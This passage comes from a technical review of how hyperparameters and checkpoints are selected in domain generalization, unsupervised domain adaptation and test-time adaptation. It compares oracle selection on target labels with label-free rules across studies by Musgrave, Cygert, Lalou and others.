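| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The advantage can't grow when the same configuration has to be used for several targets, as in the earlier example with drawings and paintings. Here, with three domains, it shrinks by 35% to 79%.

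In the first group, the joint oracle chose a configuration that scored 62.54% on real photographs, compared with 60.75% for source validation. On quickdraw, a set of rough doodles, the same configuration scored 10.81%, slightly less than source validation's 11.09%. A researcher who must use one configuration for both can't tune it fully to either, so testing on more domains makes target knowledge less useful. With three targets, the oracle still kept about two thirds of its advantage in this group.

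Yu and colleagues then reranked ten methods under a revised procedure, and several changed places. With one of the new pretrained networks, RSC rose from seventh to second and Fishr fell from third to eighth. SWAD came first in every ranking. The changes in rank can't show the effect of model selection alone, because the revised procedure also replaced networks pretrained on labelled images with networks pretrained without labels. It used two target domains at a time only for DomainNet and NICO++.

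### When a third component looks like progress

DomainBed used the oracle to choose among hyperparameter settings. Napoli and Borin isolated the effect of choosing a checkpoint by comparing two checkpoints from the same training runs: the one selected on source data and the one that performed best on target data.

Their study covers more than 410,000 experiments on three-second recordings from phones. In one group of tasks, the target was a dataset left out of training, in most cases with different people and phones. In the other, the people and phones were the same but the position of the phone on the body changed, for example from the thigh to the upper arm. They tested four network architectures with three kinds of component:

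- a training objective other than ERM;
- initial weights from pretraining on unlabelled recordings;
- a change to the network itself, such as DDG, which adjusts the network's filters to each input.

They trained each model for 10,000 steps and evaluated it every 100 steps. They then took the ten best combinations with one, two and three components, and averaged their improvement over plain ERM in percentage points:

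| Components | New dataset, source selection | New dataset, oracle | New position, source selection | New position, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.38 | 3.35 |
| Two | 2.53 | 3.53 | 2.14 | 6.48 |
| Three | 2.31 | 4.31 | 2.00 | 7.61 |

With oracle checkpoints, adding a third component raises scores by 0.78 points on new datasets and 1.13 on new positions. With source-selected checkpoints, it lowers them by 0.22 and 0.14 points, decreases small enough to suggest no benefit rather than harm. A researcher who saw only the oracle results would recommend a more complicated system that gives users no benefit.

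Napoli and Borin conclude that the additional components improve what the models can achieve, but that source validation fails to find the better checkpoints. With three components, source validation recovers 53% of the oracle's improvement on new datasets and 26% on new positions. The oracle also tends to pick earlier checkpoints. For the TS2Vec architecture, it picked step 3,500 on average, compared with about 4,700 for source validation. This fits their explanation that source accuracy often keeps rising after target accuracy has stopped.

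Part of the oracle's improvement could also be adaptive overfitting, because the oracle picks from about 100 checkpoints using the same target data that determine its score. If extra components make target accuracy fluctuate more during training, the best checkpoint will score higher even when the typical checkpoint is no better.

It is also unclear which checkpoint Napoli and Borin used for plain ERM when they calculated the oracle improvements. If they used the source-selected one, the oracle columns compare a method that had target labels with a baseline that didn't, so all those improvements are too large. The step from two components to three is unaffected, because the same baseline is subtracted from both. The uncertainty matters more for individual results. On new datasets, the ResNet-SE-5 architecture with three components scored 1.03 points below plain ERM under source selection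 and 2.80 points above it under the oracle, but ERM might have gained from the oracle too.

Even the source-selected columns depend partly on target labels, because Napoli and Borin appear to have picked the ten best combinations by target accuracy. There are 19 possible combinations with one component, 96 with two and 144 with three, so the top ten come from an increasingly large pool. This could explain part of the rise from one component to two, but not why the improvement stopped at three, since the larger pool should have pushed the result higher.

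### Near-ties between checkpoints

Several checkpoints often have nearly the same source validation accuracy, and the choice among them can matter as much as the choice of method. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, kept every checkpoint whose source accuracy was within half a point of the best. From these they chose the one whose confidence best matched its accuracy on the source data. If the match were exact, predictions made with 80% confidence would be right 80% of the time. They applied this rule to 540 training runs with five methods on PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita.

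The new rule picked a different checkpoint from ordinary source validation in 264 runs. On the two datasets not used to develop the rule, target accuracy rose by 0.21 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.50. Some individual runs changed much more than this average. Across all 540 runs, target accuracy fell in 118, including 76 where it fell by at least one point. In the worst 5% of runs, the loss was about 3 points or more.

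Those losses are as large as many reported leads over ERM. A comparison based on a few runs per method could therefore come out differently if researchers broke near-ties another way, even without looking at any target labels. Averaging over many runs removes most of this effect, but not systematic errors like the one from source validation on Colored MNIST.

Liu and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on source data can always pick the best checkpoint if the target can be anything. When two checkpoints classify an input differently, the target could consist of that input alone, and its true label could match either prediction. The source data are the same in both cases, as in the two deployments that Jhawar and Wang constructed, so the rule picks the same checkpoint in both and is wrong in one. The proof allows targets far stranger than any real one, so it doesn't rule out good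 selection when the shift is limited in some known way.

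## How much of the reported gain in unsupervised domain adaptation survives without target labels?

In unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA), researchers have unlabelled target data and could select models with any of the label-free rules. For years, most used target labels instead.

### What researchers used in their code

Musgrave and colleagues examined 49 UDA papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2021. Official code was available for 35 of them, and it showed how the researchers had selected their models:

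| Selection rule in the code | Papers |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on all target labels | 30 |
| Accuracy on a labelled subset of the target | 2 |
| Target accuracy combined with the consistency of predictions | 1 |
| Source accuracy | 1 |
| Entropy of the target predictions | 1 |

Thirty-three of the 35 papers used target labels. Only 11 of these papers mentioned a selection rule, and the code matched the description in two. Six papers named reverse validation, importance weighting or DEV, none of which needs target labels. The code for five of these used the oracle, and the code for the sixth used entropy. Released code can differ from what researchers ran for a paper, but a mismatch this common means readers could not rely on the written description.

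This audit describes practice up to 2021. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) later reviewed the original papers behind 17 "shallow" methods, which adjust the data or their features without training a deep network. Most of these methods are older than the ones in the first audit. Only four were clearly selected with a rule that needs no target labels. Another four had no hyperparameters to select, and for five the papers used fixed settings or described no procedure. Two came from a single paper that mentioned cross-validation without specifying the domain. One method was tuned on part of the target, and the procedure for the last was unclear.

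More recent papers suggest the problem has continued. *Can We Evaluate Domain Adaptation Models Without Target-Domain Labels?* (2023) states that most existing UDA methods still need target labels for model selection. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) treats oracle selection as a past practice but considers model selection unresolved. Its experiments select models on a separate labelled validation split and report accuracy on an untouched test set, which prevents adaptive overfitting, but a user would still need labels.

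### Smaller leads after retuning

The published gains also depended on weak baselines. A common baseline is DANN, an early deep adaptation method that trains a network until a second network can no longer distinguish its source features from its target features. Few researchers retrained the baselines, so DANN's scores stayed low while newer methods improved. On the Office-Home task where newer methods had the largest average lead over DANN, that lead grew from 4.0 points in 2017 papers to 20.3 points in 2021 papers.

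Musgrave and colleagues reimplemented methods from 20 papers and tested them on 19 transfer tasks, each with one source and one target. Twelve tasks came from Office-Home and six from Office31, a smaller collection of photographs of office objects. The last task was adapting from plain handwritten digits (MNIST) to digits on coloured backgrounds. For each method and task, they tried 100 random hyperparameter settings, used the oracle to pick the best one, and trained four more models with that setting. They reported accuracy on separate target images.

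| Benchmark | Baseline | Largest lead in 2021 papers | Largest lead after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office31 | Source-only model | 26.5 points | 16.4 points |
| Office31 | DANN | 15.7 points | 5.6 points |
| Office-Home | Source-only model | 32.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Office-Home | DANN | 20.3 points | 7.9 points |

Each figure comes from the single task with the largest lead, which can differ between the two columns. The published lead of 20.3 points was for adapting from product photographs to art. On that task, the best retuned method scored 64.2% and DANN 60.7%, a lead of only 3.5 points. Over all 12 Office-Home tasks, the best method, MCC, averaged 69.8%, compared with 65.7% for DANN and 62.6% for the source-only model. (MCC trains the model to avoid dividing its probability between classes that are easily confused.)

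The oracle still selected every model, so missing target labels did not cause these leads to shrink. Much of the earlier advantage over DANN probably came from comparing new, well-tuned methods with its old scores. Musgrave and colleagues also trained on 20% fewer images and averaged accuracy over classes instead of images, which may explain some of the change.

### The cost of three label-free rules

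Musgrave and colleagues then withheld the labels on 11 of the tasks. They tested information maximization (IM), which rewards confident and varied predictions; DEV, which reweights source errors; and SND, which rewards dense groups of similar target images. SND scores were inversely related to accuracy, so they added a version that selects for low scores. They needed target labels to find this relationship, so the reversed rule is not fully label-free.

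The next table gives averages newly calculated from their results. The filter is the 98% threshold on source accuracy described earlier. Oracle selection among all methods averaged about 82%.

| Rule | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, with filter | Oracle gap, rule also chooses the method | Oracle gap, method fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IM | 68.2% | 68.7% | 13.9 points | 7.0 points |
| DEV | 3.1% | 67.5% | 14.8 points | 9.0 points |
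| Reversed SND | 44.2% | 63.8% | 18.4 points | 7.1 points |
| SND | 3.2% | 3.2% | 79.0 points | 20.9 points |

(Both columns of gaps include the filter.)

SND did no better than guessing, and neither did DEV without the filter. Even the better rules lowered accuracy by far more than the usual gap between methods. With oracle selection, the best method beat DANN by 0.4 to 5.6 points on these 11 tasks. A user would therefore gain more from a better selection rule than from replacing DANN with the newest method.

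The gaps are smaller when the user has already chosen a method, partly because the oracle then has fewer models to choose from. Some pairs of method and rule worked well. MCC scored 3.3 points lower on average with DEV than with the oracle, and the gap varied little between tasks. Other pairs were unpredictable. RTN scored 11.0 points lower on average with DEV, with a standard deviation of 19.5. A small gap can also mean that the method had little gain to lose. BSP scored only 1.2 points lower with IM than with the oracle, but on Office-Home it did not beat the source-only model even with oracle selection.

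These figures can't be subtracted from those in the retuning experiment, because they come from different training runs and different target images. For example, the models selected with IM appear to be worse than the source-only model on seven of the 11 tasks, but the two scores come from different images. For the figures here, Musgrave and colleagues measured accuracy on the target training images and used those same images for oracle selection. Some of the gap is therefore adaptive overfitting, especially on Office31, where some domains have only a few hundred images.

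### When no adaptation would have been better

In their 2022 follow-up, Musgrave and colleagues directly compared the selected models with the source-only model. They trained ten methods on 31 tasks, including 12 new ones from DomainNet-126, and saved a million checkpoints. They tested 35 versions of label-free selection rules and paired each method with the rule whose scores best matched its target accuracy.

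Every training run started from the source-only model, so a good rule could always select that model if adaptation did not improve on it. The next table shows how many points, on average, four of the methods gained over that model. The gains were calculated for this report from the published accuracies, which average the five training runs that each rule ranked highest.

| Method and its rule | Office31: oracle | Office31: label-free | Office-Home: oracle | Office-Home: label-free | DomainNet-126: oracle | DomainNet-126: label-free |
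|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC, ClassAMI | 5.8 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 5.2 | 11.3 | 10.6 |
| ATDOC, BNM | 2.7 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| DANN, source validation | 4.7 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 0.4 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| GVB, source validation | 4.4 | −2.9 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 7.3 | 0.0 |

MCC kept about a third of its gain on Office31, three fifths on Office-Home and over nine tenths on DomainNet-126. DANN kept almost none of its gain on any of them. On DomainNet-126, this was because source validation scored the starting checkpoint highest and so selected a model that had not been adapted. The same happened with all six methods that used source validation.

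On Office31, the selected models did worse than the source-only model in 30 of the 60 combinations of method and task, and better in only 21. Some losses were large. GVB scored 54.9% when adapting from webcam pictures to Amazon product photographs, compared with 71.5% without adaptation. The results were better on Office-Home, where the selected models beat the source-only model in 62 of 120 combinations and did worse in 31.

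The choice of rule also changed the order of the methods. ATDOC, which learns from labels predicted for similar images, was eighth of ten under the oracle and fourth with its label-free rule. GVB fell from fourth to seventh. MCC and two other methods, BNM and IM, took the first three places either way. (BNM and IM are training methods here, although the same formulas can serve as selection rules.)

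A user might do worse than these results suggest, because Musgrave and colleagues needed target labels to find the best rule for each method. They left the digit task out of that choice, so only that task tests the pairings on data not used to choose them. There, the oracle raised DANN to 92.2%, but source validation again chose the unadapted model, at 57.6%. Without the oracle, only ATDOC beat the source-only model, by 1.1 points, while MCC fell to 49.9%. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one task with a much smaller network than the others, but it shows that a rule can work well on 30 tasks and fail on another.

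### SKADA-Bench and other kinds of data

Most of this evidence comes from photographs and drawings of objects. Lalou and colleagues tested 20 shallow methods on eight real datasets of images, text, tables and brain signals, with 51 shifts in total. They also simulated four kinds of shift.

They used nested cross-validation to keep selection separate from the final test. For each shift, they

1. set aside 20% of the source and target data for testing;
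2. split the rest into training and validation parts five times;
3. trained every hyperparameter setting on the training parts and scored it on the validation parts;
4. retrained with the setting that had the best average score and measured its accuracy on the test data;
5. repeated everything for five different test splits.

The study compared several label-free selection rules with an oracle that used the labels of the target validation splits. The oracle never used the test labels, so adaptive overfitting to them can't explain its advantage.

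The oracle's validation scores correlated at 0.98 with test accuracy. Among the label-free rules, reverse validation reached 0.71 and importance weighting 0.56. MixVal, which checks predictions on blends of target images, reached 0.34. Entropy, DEV and SND were all at 0.06 or below. Even the better rules left much uncertainty, since models with a reverse-validation score near 1 had accuracies anywhere between 50% and 100%. These correlations pool all the datasets and methods, so they partly reflect how well a rule distinguishes easy datasets from hard ones. A user with one dataset needs the rule to distinguish good settings from bad ones on that dataset.

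LinOT, which shifts and rescales the source features to match the target features, ranked best under label-free selection. The next table compares it with the source-only model and with EntOT, a more flexible method that matches individual source examples to target examples. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on labelled target data.

| Dataset | Source-only | LinOT | EntOT | Trained on target labels |
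|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office31 (images) | 65% | 66% | 64% | 89% |
| Office-Home (images) | 56% | 57% | 58% | 80% |
| MNIST/USPS (digits) | 54% | 64% | 60% | 96% |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 59% | 82% | 83% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews (text) | 70% | 70% | 62% | 73% |
| Mushrooms (tabular) | 72% | 76% | 75% | 100% |
| Phishing (tabular) | 91% | 91% | 86% | 97% |
| BCI (brain signals) | 55% | 61% | 54% | 64% |

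LinOT improved on the source-only model by about 6 points on average and was never worse. EntOT did well on 20 Newsgroups but lost 8 points on Amazon reviews. Seven of the 20 methods ranked below the source-only model.

LinOT and second-placed CORAL had no hyperparameters in their original papers, so a bad selection rule could do them little harm. When Lalou and colleagues replaced the oracle with the best label-free rule, EntOT and two other methods lost up to 10% in accuracy. The researchers suggest that these methods have more hyperparameters or are more sensitive to them. As in domain generalization, an oracle comparison would favour such methods.

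On simulated data, adaptation can work without target labels when the method suits the shift, but users rarely know which kind of shift they have. EntOT raised accuracy from 66% to 82%, the same as training on the target, when the relation between inputs and labels changed, but lowered it from 85% to 60% when only the class proportions changed.

Lalou and colleagues also tested seven deep methods on four of the datasets. MCC ranked first, as it did for Musgrave and colleagues. It beat the source-only model by 8 points on both the digits and Office-Home and by 6 on Office31, but did not beat it on the brain signals. DANN gained only 1 or 2 points on the two office datasets and lost 13 on the brain signals. The deep results are less certain because they come from a single test split.

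All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Lalou and colleagues reported each method with whichever selection rule gave it the highest average target accuracy on the real datasets. They therefore used target labels to choose the rule, although the rule itself selects models without them, as did Musgrave and colleagues in their follow-up.

### When the target lacks some classes

Selection seems harder in partial domain adaptation, where some source classes don't occur in the target. A method can then match target images to absent classes, and the user doesn't know which classes are absent. Salvador and colleagues compared six adaptation methods and the source-only model on Office-Home and VisDA under seven selection strategies. Four strategies used no target labels, two used a few, and one was the oracle.

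When models were selected without target labels, accuracy fell by up to 30 points, and the loss depended heavily on the selection rule. For the method BA3US on VisDA, the best label-free rule lowered accuracy by 2.1 points and the worst by 16.6. Of the 49 combinations of method and selection rule, including those that used target labels, only one gave consistently good results on both benchmarks.

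The selection rules could fail completely on their own, so Salvador and colleagues added a heuristic. On one Office-Home task, it raised the accuracy of the SND-selected model from 5.0% to 49.7% for the method SAFN and from 17.7% to 55.2% for JUMBOT. But on VisDA, it lowered the accuracy of the DEV-selected BA3US model from 37.0% to 34.9%.

Random seeds and network design also make the published gains hard to interpret. Even with the oracle, accuracy on a single task could have a standard deviation of up to 8.4 points between seeds. SAFN averaged 74.7% on Office-Home in a reproduction with its original network design, but 63.3% with the simpler design that Salvador and colleagues used for every method. The source-only model scored 61.9% with the simpler design, so comparing that score with SAFN's result from the original design would show a gain of 12.8 points instead of 1.4.

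### Which findings carry over

Across the studies, SND is unreliable, and label-free selection removes part of the gain, by an amount that varies between methods. MCC did well in both benchmarks that tested it with label-free rules, while DANN gained little or nothing on most datasets.

Studies disagree on the best rule for choosing a model without target labels. Musgrave and colleagues recommended ClassAMI or source validation. When Xiong and colleagues tested both on medical images in 2026, the models chosen by ClassAMI averaged 79.7%, compared with 80.7% for source validation and 81.5% for DEVN. The ranking also depended on the type of scan. Of the five single rules that did best overall, IM was the worst on brain scans and the best on chest X-rays. Lalou and colleagues found reverse validation the most useful, but it required too much training for them to apply it to deep methods, and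 Musgrave and colleagues didn't test it.

Users therefore can't rely on the selection rule that performed best on one benchmark. The safest results came from methods with little to tune, and from including the source-only model among the candidates. Including that model helps only if the rule selects it when it is the best candidate.

### When rivals are selected by different rules

Some tables compare a method that uses a label-free rule with other methods that use the oracle, as in *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method, DPTM, adapts a model without the source data. It keeps the model's most confident predictions on target images as labels. It then uses an image generator to turn the remaining images into examples of assigned classes in the same style, trains on both groups, and repeats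 the process.

DPTM's two main hyperparameters are how confident a prediction must be and how many rounds to run. On Terra Incognita, the wildlife photographs, Huang and colleagues tried three confidence thresholds and up to ten rounds. They chose among the resulting models using the nuclear norm of the predictions, the label-free score called BNM above. DPTM averaged 67.8%. The best rival scored 55.4%, although every rival's score was its best target accuracy as measured with the labels.

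This arrangement puts DPTM at a disadvantage. As before, let $U$ be a method's accuracy with a label-free rule and $g$ its oracle gap, so that its oracle accuracy is $O = U + g$. For a new method N and a rival R, the lead in such a table is

$$U_N - O_R = (U_N - U_R) - g_R = (O_N - O_R) - g_N.$$

Some tables compare a new method's score under a label-free selection rule with a rival's score under the oracle. If neither method scores worse with the oracle than with a label-free rule, any lead the new method has would be at least as large if both used label-free rules or both used the oracle. A win in such a table is therefore strong evidence for the new method, but a loss may only reflect the difference in selection. This puts researchers at a disadvantage if they stop using target labels but copy their rivals' published scores, since most of those scores came from the oracle.

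DPTM's 12.4-point lead is thus not a product of oracle selection, but it may have other causes. Huang and colleagues copied the competing methods' scores from another paper, and DPTM relies on a large pretrained image generator. On the other hand, the two strongest competing methods come from a paper on few-shot fine-tuning, so they were probably also trained on a few labelled target images. DPTM's selection rule can be misleading because it repeats part of the training objective, which already includes a term that increases the nuclear norm. Huang and colleagues don't report DPTM's oracle score on this dataset, so it is unknown how much the rule lowers DPTM's score compared with oracle selection.

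The reverse arrangement is worse. If the new method uses the oracle and the rival a label-free rule, the lead becomes

$$O_N - U_R = (U_N - U_R) + g_N = (O_N - O_R) + g_R,$$

which exaggerates the lead in both fair comparisons. It can even turn a method that loses both into a winner, as in this invented example:

| | Label-free rule | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 64% | 70% |
| Rival | 67% | 72% |

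The new method is 3 points behind its rival when both use label-free rules and 2 points behind when both use the oracle. But a table that reports the new method's oracle result (70%) beside the rival's label-free result (67%) shows the new method 3 points ahead. *RLSbench* (2023), a benchmark for shifts that also change the proportions of the classes, warns that inconsistent selection can make an improvement seem to come from the method. It reports results with oracle stopping separately, in appendices.

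Readers often can't tell whether a table's settings were chosen using target labels. In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues used one fixed setting for DPTM on all four benchmarks and did not explain how they chose it. With that setting, DPTM scored 91.2% on Office-Home, compared with 81.1% for ProDe, its strongest rival. The threshold they used was the best of the three they tested on Office-Home. With the strictest threshold, DPTM scored 80.7%, slightly less than ProDe.

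## Does the ranking of test-time adaptation methods survive realistic selection?

Choosing a configuration is harder in test-time adaptation (TTA) than in ordinary UDA because the model keeps updating during use. Some updates reinforce wrong predictions, and without labels to correct them, the errors can accumulate. A configuration that works on a short stream may therefore ruin the model on a long one.

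Suppose a team compares two learning rates. With the high one, accuracy starts at 70% and falls by 2 points for every 1,000 images as errors accumulate. With the low one, accuracy stays at 65%. Over a stream of $n$ thousand images, the high learning rate averages $70 - n$ percent, so it is better on streams shorter than 5,000 images and worse on longer ones. An oracle with 2,000 labelled images would choose the high learning rate, which averages 68% on them but would average only 50% on 20,000 images.

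Periodically resetting the model to its original state stops errors from accumulating. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes an online setting in which researchers reset the model after each domain. But a deployed system may have no indication of when the domain changes, and in continual TTA the model carries its updates from one domain into the next.

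### A benchmark that used the oracle

Researchers had tested test-time adaptation methods under such different conditions that it was hard to tell how much progress they had made. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared nine methods in a shared benchmark, with an oracle that used target labels to select the configurations. The methods were so sensitive to their hyperparameters that, without the oracle, a low score might have reflected poor tuning rather than a poor method.

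Even if a researcher uses target labels to pick the best update for each batch, the model can still go wrong, because an update that suits the current batch may be bad for later ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore used two protocols. One restarts from the original model for every batch, so no choice can affect a later batch. The other lets the updates carry over and uses the labels to choose hyperparameters for the stream.

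Even with oracle selection, no method could handle every common kind of shift. The oracle makes this negative finding more convincing, because a user choosing among the same configurations without labels could not expect to do better. But it is less suitable for ranking the methods. Cygert and colleagues object that it overstates the performance users would get and can favour methods with more hyperparameters.

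They also found few alternatives to it in earlier work. They list 11 papers, including one of their own, that give the final hyperparameters but not the method for choosing them. They knew of only two papers that selected hyperparameters without target labels, both by tuning on another dataset.

### Seven methods under five label-free rules

Cygert and colleagues compared seven methods:

- TENT makes predictions more confident by adjusting only the network's normalization layers, which rescale its internal signals.
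- EATA also makes predictions more confident, but it skips uncertain or redundant images and penalizes changes to important weights.
- SAR skips unreliable images, favours solutions that small changes to the weights do not upset, and sometimes resets the model.
- AdaContrast updates all the weights so that altered copies of an image get similar features and predictions.
- RMT-SF also learns from altered copies and keeps the features close to those of the source-only model. It is a variant of RMT that does not replay source data.
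- MEMO adapts to one image at a time, using altered copies of it, and then resets the model.
- LAME changes only the model's predictions and has no hyperparameters to select.

Each method except LAME had eight configurations, combining four learning rates with two momentum values. EATA and SAR had eight more, with random values for their own hyperparameters, so the oracle had twice as many candidates for these two methods.

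The five datasets were CIFAR100-C, ImageNet-C, DomainNet-126 (with photographs as the source), ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2. ImageNet-R shows objects in forms such as cartoons and origami, and ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's.

The next table shows average accuracy over the five datasets, calculated for this report from the scores for each dataset in the 2024 preprint (a conference version appeared in 2026). The source-only model averaged 44.2%.

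| Method | Oracle | Source accuracy | Another dataset | Consistency | SND | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 51.2% | 51.1% | 50.6% | 20.6% | 50.8% | 48.7% |
| EATA | 51.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 46.9% | 41.0% | 13.3% |
| SAR | 49.0% | 46.4% | 45.2% | 46.1% | 46.1% | 26.0% |
| MEMO | 48.9% | 48.4% | 48.5% | 47.7% | 48.3% | 47.3% |
| RMT-SF | 48.9% | 46.9% | 48.0% | 42.7% | 46.9% | 45.9% |
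| TENT | 48.3% | 46.8% | 48.1% | 47.2% | 42.5% | 16.4% |
| LAME | 32.4% | 32.4% | 32.4% | 32.4% | 32.4% | 32.4% |

AdaContrast came first under the oracle and under four of the five label-free rules, but last under consistency, which is part of its training objective. EATA fell from second under the oracle to between third and seventh under the label-free rules. TENT was sixth under the oracle but beat EATA under every label-free rule except source accuracy. MEMO was fourth under the oracle, nearly tied with RMT-SF, and rose to first or second under all five label-free rules.

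LAME's average is misleading. LAME stayed within 0.6 points of the source-only model on four datasets but scored 1.07% on ImageNetV2, where the source-only model scored 58.72%. Selection can't explain the ImageNetV2 score because LAME has nothing to select. A technical fault seems more likely.

The separate scores also show that there was little to gain on some datasets. On DomainNet-126, the source-only model scored 54.71%, and even with oracle selection, only AdaContrast beat it. On ImageNetV2, TENT, EATA, SAR and RMT-SF beat the source-only model with oracle selection, but by at most 0.21 points, which could be due to luck in the selection.

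### EATA and TENT on ImageNet-C

The largest reversal between EATA and TENT occurred on ImageNet-C, where the source-only model scored 17.97%.

| Selection | EATA | TENT | EATA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 35.98% | 31.37% | 4.61 |
| 100 target labels | 32.25% | 30.29% | 1.96 |
| Source accuracy | 28.87% | 27.98% | 0.89 |
| Consistency | 23.39% | 29.79% | −6.40 |
| SND | 19.34% | 27.97% | −8.63 |
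| Median configuration | 18.74% | 28.83% | −10.09 |
| Another dataset | 14.60% | 31.08% | −16.48 |
| Entropy | 1.96% | 1.52% | 0.44 |

EATA has better oracle scores than TENT, but a user who tuned both methods on CIFAR100-C would get 31.08% from TENT and 14.60% from EATA. EATA's result is worse than not adapting at all.

This may be because EATA is more sensitive to its settings. Its best configuration was about 17 points better than its median one, while TENT's was only 2.5 points better. EATA can outperform TENT on this dataset, but only if the team finds the right settings. Tuning on another dataset leaves an oracle gap of 21.4 points for EATA and 0.3 for TENT. An oracle table leaves out both losses, so it doesn't show that TENT is easier to tune.

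EATA's 14.60% is an uncertain estimate, because its standard deviation over three runs was 12.38 points, compared with 0.06 for TENT. A user would still risk getting a bad run.

ImageNet-C alone accounts for all of EATA's fall in the ranking when the researchers tuned on another dataset. Without ImageNet-C, EATA comes third with both this rule and the oracle. On the other four datasets, it averages 54.3% with the label-free choice, compared with 52.3% for TENT.

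Settings may also transfer less well between networks. Cygert and colleagues used one network for CIFAR100-C and another for the other datasets. When they moved settings from ImageNet-C to the three datasets that used the same network, no method scored more than 1.9 points below the oracle. The two largest losses, EATA's on ImageNet-C and SAR's on CIFAR100-C (from 60.0% to 45.7%), occurred when the network changed. The images and the number of classes changed too, so the network may not be the cause.

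### What happens on longer streams

A method that is easy to tune on one stream can be hard to tune on another. Cygert and colleagues made the streams for CIFAR100-C and ImageNet-R ten times longer by repeating the test data. The next table gives results for CIFAR100-C. The settings from another dataset are those that worked best on ImageNet-C at its normal length. The source-only model scored 53.6%.

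| Method | Oracle, normal | Oracle, long | Another dataset, normal | Another dataset, long | Median, normal | Median, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 60.2% | 60.4% | 59.6% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 13.9% |
| EATA | 62.4% | 62.5% | 61.9% | 62.2% | 60.5% | 52.1% |
| SAR | 60.0% | 54.6% | 45.7% | 47.0% | 57.0% | 40.9% |
| AdaContrast | 64.4% | 49.5% | 63.7% | 49.5% | 48.5% | 19.9% |
| RMT-SF | 60.3% | 60.8% | 60.0% | 31.5% | 60.1% | 56.0% |
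| MEMO | 61.3% | 61.3% | 61.1% | 61.1% | 60.8% | 60.8% |

The longer stream did not affect TENT's oracle score. But the score of its median configuration fell by about 41 points, and the settings from ImageNet-C, which had been nearly optimal, now scored 28.7%. EATA scored 62.2% with settings chosen in the same way. So EATA was much easier to tune than TENT here, the opposite of the result on ImageNet-C.

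With oracle selection, AdaContrast fell from first to last and scored below the source-only model. Better selection could not have prevented this, because the oracle had already chosen the best of the eight configurations.

MEMO's scores are the same because it resets after every image, so earlier images can't affect later predictions. The researchers therefore reused its results from the normal stream.

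Longer streams also undermined a promising approach, which was to use different selection rules for different adaptation methods. On the normal streams, consistency had worked fairly well for TENT, EATA and SAR, and SND had worked fairly well for AdaContrast, RMT-SF and MEMO. With these pairings, the average oracle gap ranged from 0.4 points for AdaContrast to 4.0 for EATA. But Cygert and colleagues had identified the pairings from the same results used to calculate these gaps, so the pairings needed a new test. On the long ImageNet-R stream, SND chose an AdaContrast configuration that scored 7.4%, while the oracle's choice scored 36.8%.

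For users who have labelled source data, selecting configurations by source accuracy was safer. On the long streams, the results stayed within 5.8 points of the oracle. A collapsed model usually does badly on source images too, so users can reject it this way even when they can't identify the best configuration.

All these tests still make selection easier than it would be in deployment. Cygert and colleagues chose a configuration after running every candidate on the whole stream, but a user needs predictions as the images arrive. The user could run all the candidates in parallel and follow the one that currently has the best label-free score, but which one that is can change. On ImageNet-R, the SAR configuration that first had the best consistency score was a good one, but its accuracy then declined, and the best configuration overtook it on consistency only after about 1,100 batches.

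### The price of resetting

MEMO was the only method that stayed close to its oracle accuracy under every label-free rule. Its largest gap across the five datasets was 2.7 points, while EATA's was 41.4. But on ImageNet-C, MEMO reached only 25.0% even with the oracle, so TENT with settings from another dataset beat it by 6 points.

MEMO is also roughly 40 times slower than TENT. It took more than six hours on CIFAR100-C, compared with eight minutes for TENT, and 13 hours on ImageNet-C, compared with 21 minutes.

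Most TTA benchmarks let a method take as long as it needs. *Tempora Characterising the Time Contingent Utility of Online Test Time Adaptation* (2026) criticizes this because late predictions may be useless. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* supplies data at a constant speed, so a slow method can adapt to fewer images. Under these conditions, SHOT (2020) beat SAR (2023). MEMO would probably also lose much of its advantage on a fast stream, so a comparison that rewards easy tuning but ignores running time would favour it too much.

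### How far 100 labels go

Cygert and colleagues also selected configurations using the labels of 100 random target images. The next table compares this with the other selection strategies across 30 combinations of six adaptation methods and five datasets, excluding LAME. The gaps were calculated for this report from the published accuracies.

| Selection | Average oracle gap (points) | Largest oracle gap (points) |
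|---|---|---|
| 100 target labels | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Source accuracy | 1.7 | 7.1 |
| Another dataset | 1.8 | 21.4 |
| SND | 3.6 | 23.0 |
| Median configuration | 3.7 | 17.2 |
| Consistency | 7.7 | 36.9 |
| Entropy | 16.6 | 54.8 |

With 100 labels, the selected configuration was within one point of the oracle in 20 of the 30 combinations. The largest gaps were 3.7 points for EATA on ImageNet-C and 2.2 points for AdaContrast on DomainNet-126. Five of the ten combinations with gaps above one point were on ImageNet-C.

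Tuning on another dataset scored higher than selecting with 100 labels in 20 of the 30 combinations, although Cygert and colleagues describe the labels as a consistent improvement over label-free selection. The labels helped mainly by ruling out configurations that failed badly. A sample of 100 images is too small to reliably separate two configurations whose accuracy differs by a point, but it can easily reveal one whose accuracy has collapsed to 10%.

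With 100 labels, the ranking also stayed close to the oracle's. AdaContrast and EATA kept the first two places, and TENT remained sixth. SAR, MEMO and RMT-SF were within 0.2 points of one another.

Users could also choose which images to label. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Test-Time Adaptation by Synergizing Active Learning and Model Selection* (2024) combines this with model selection.

### Why batch size changes the answer

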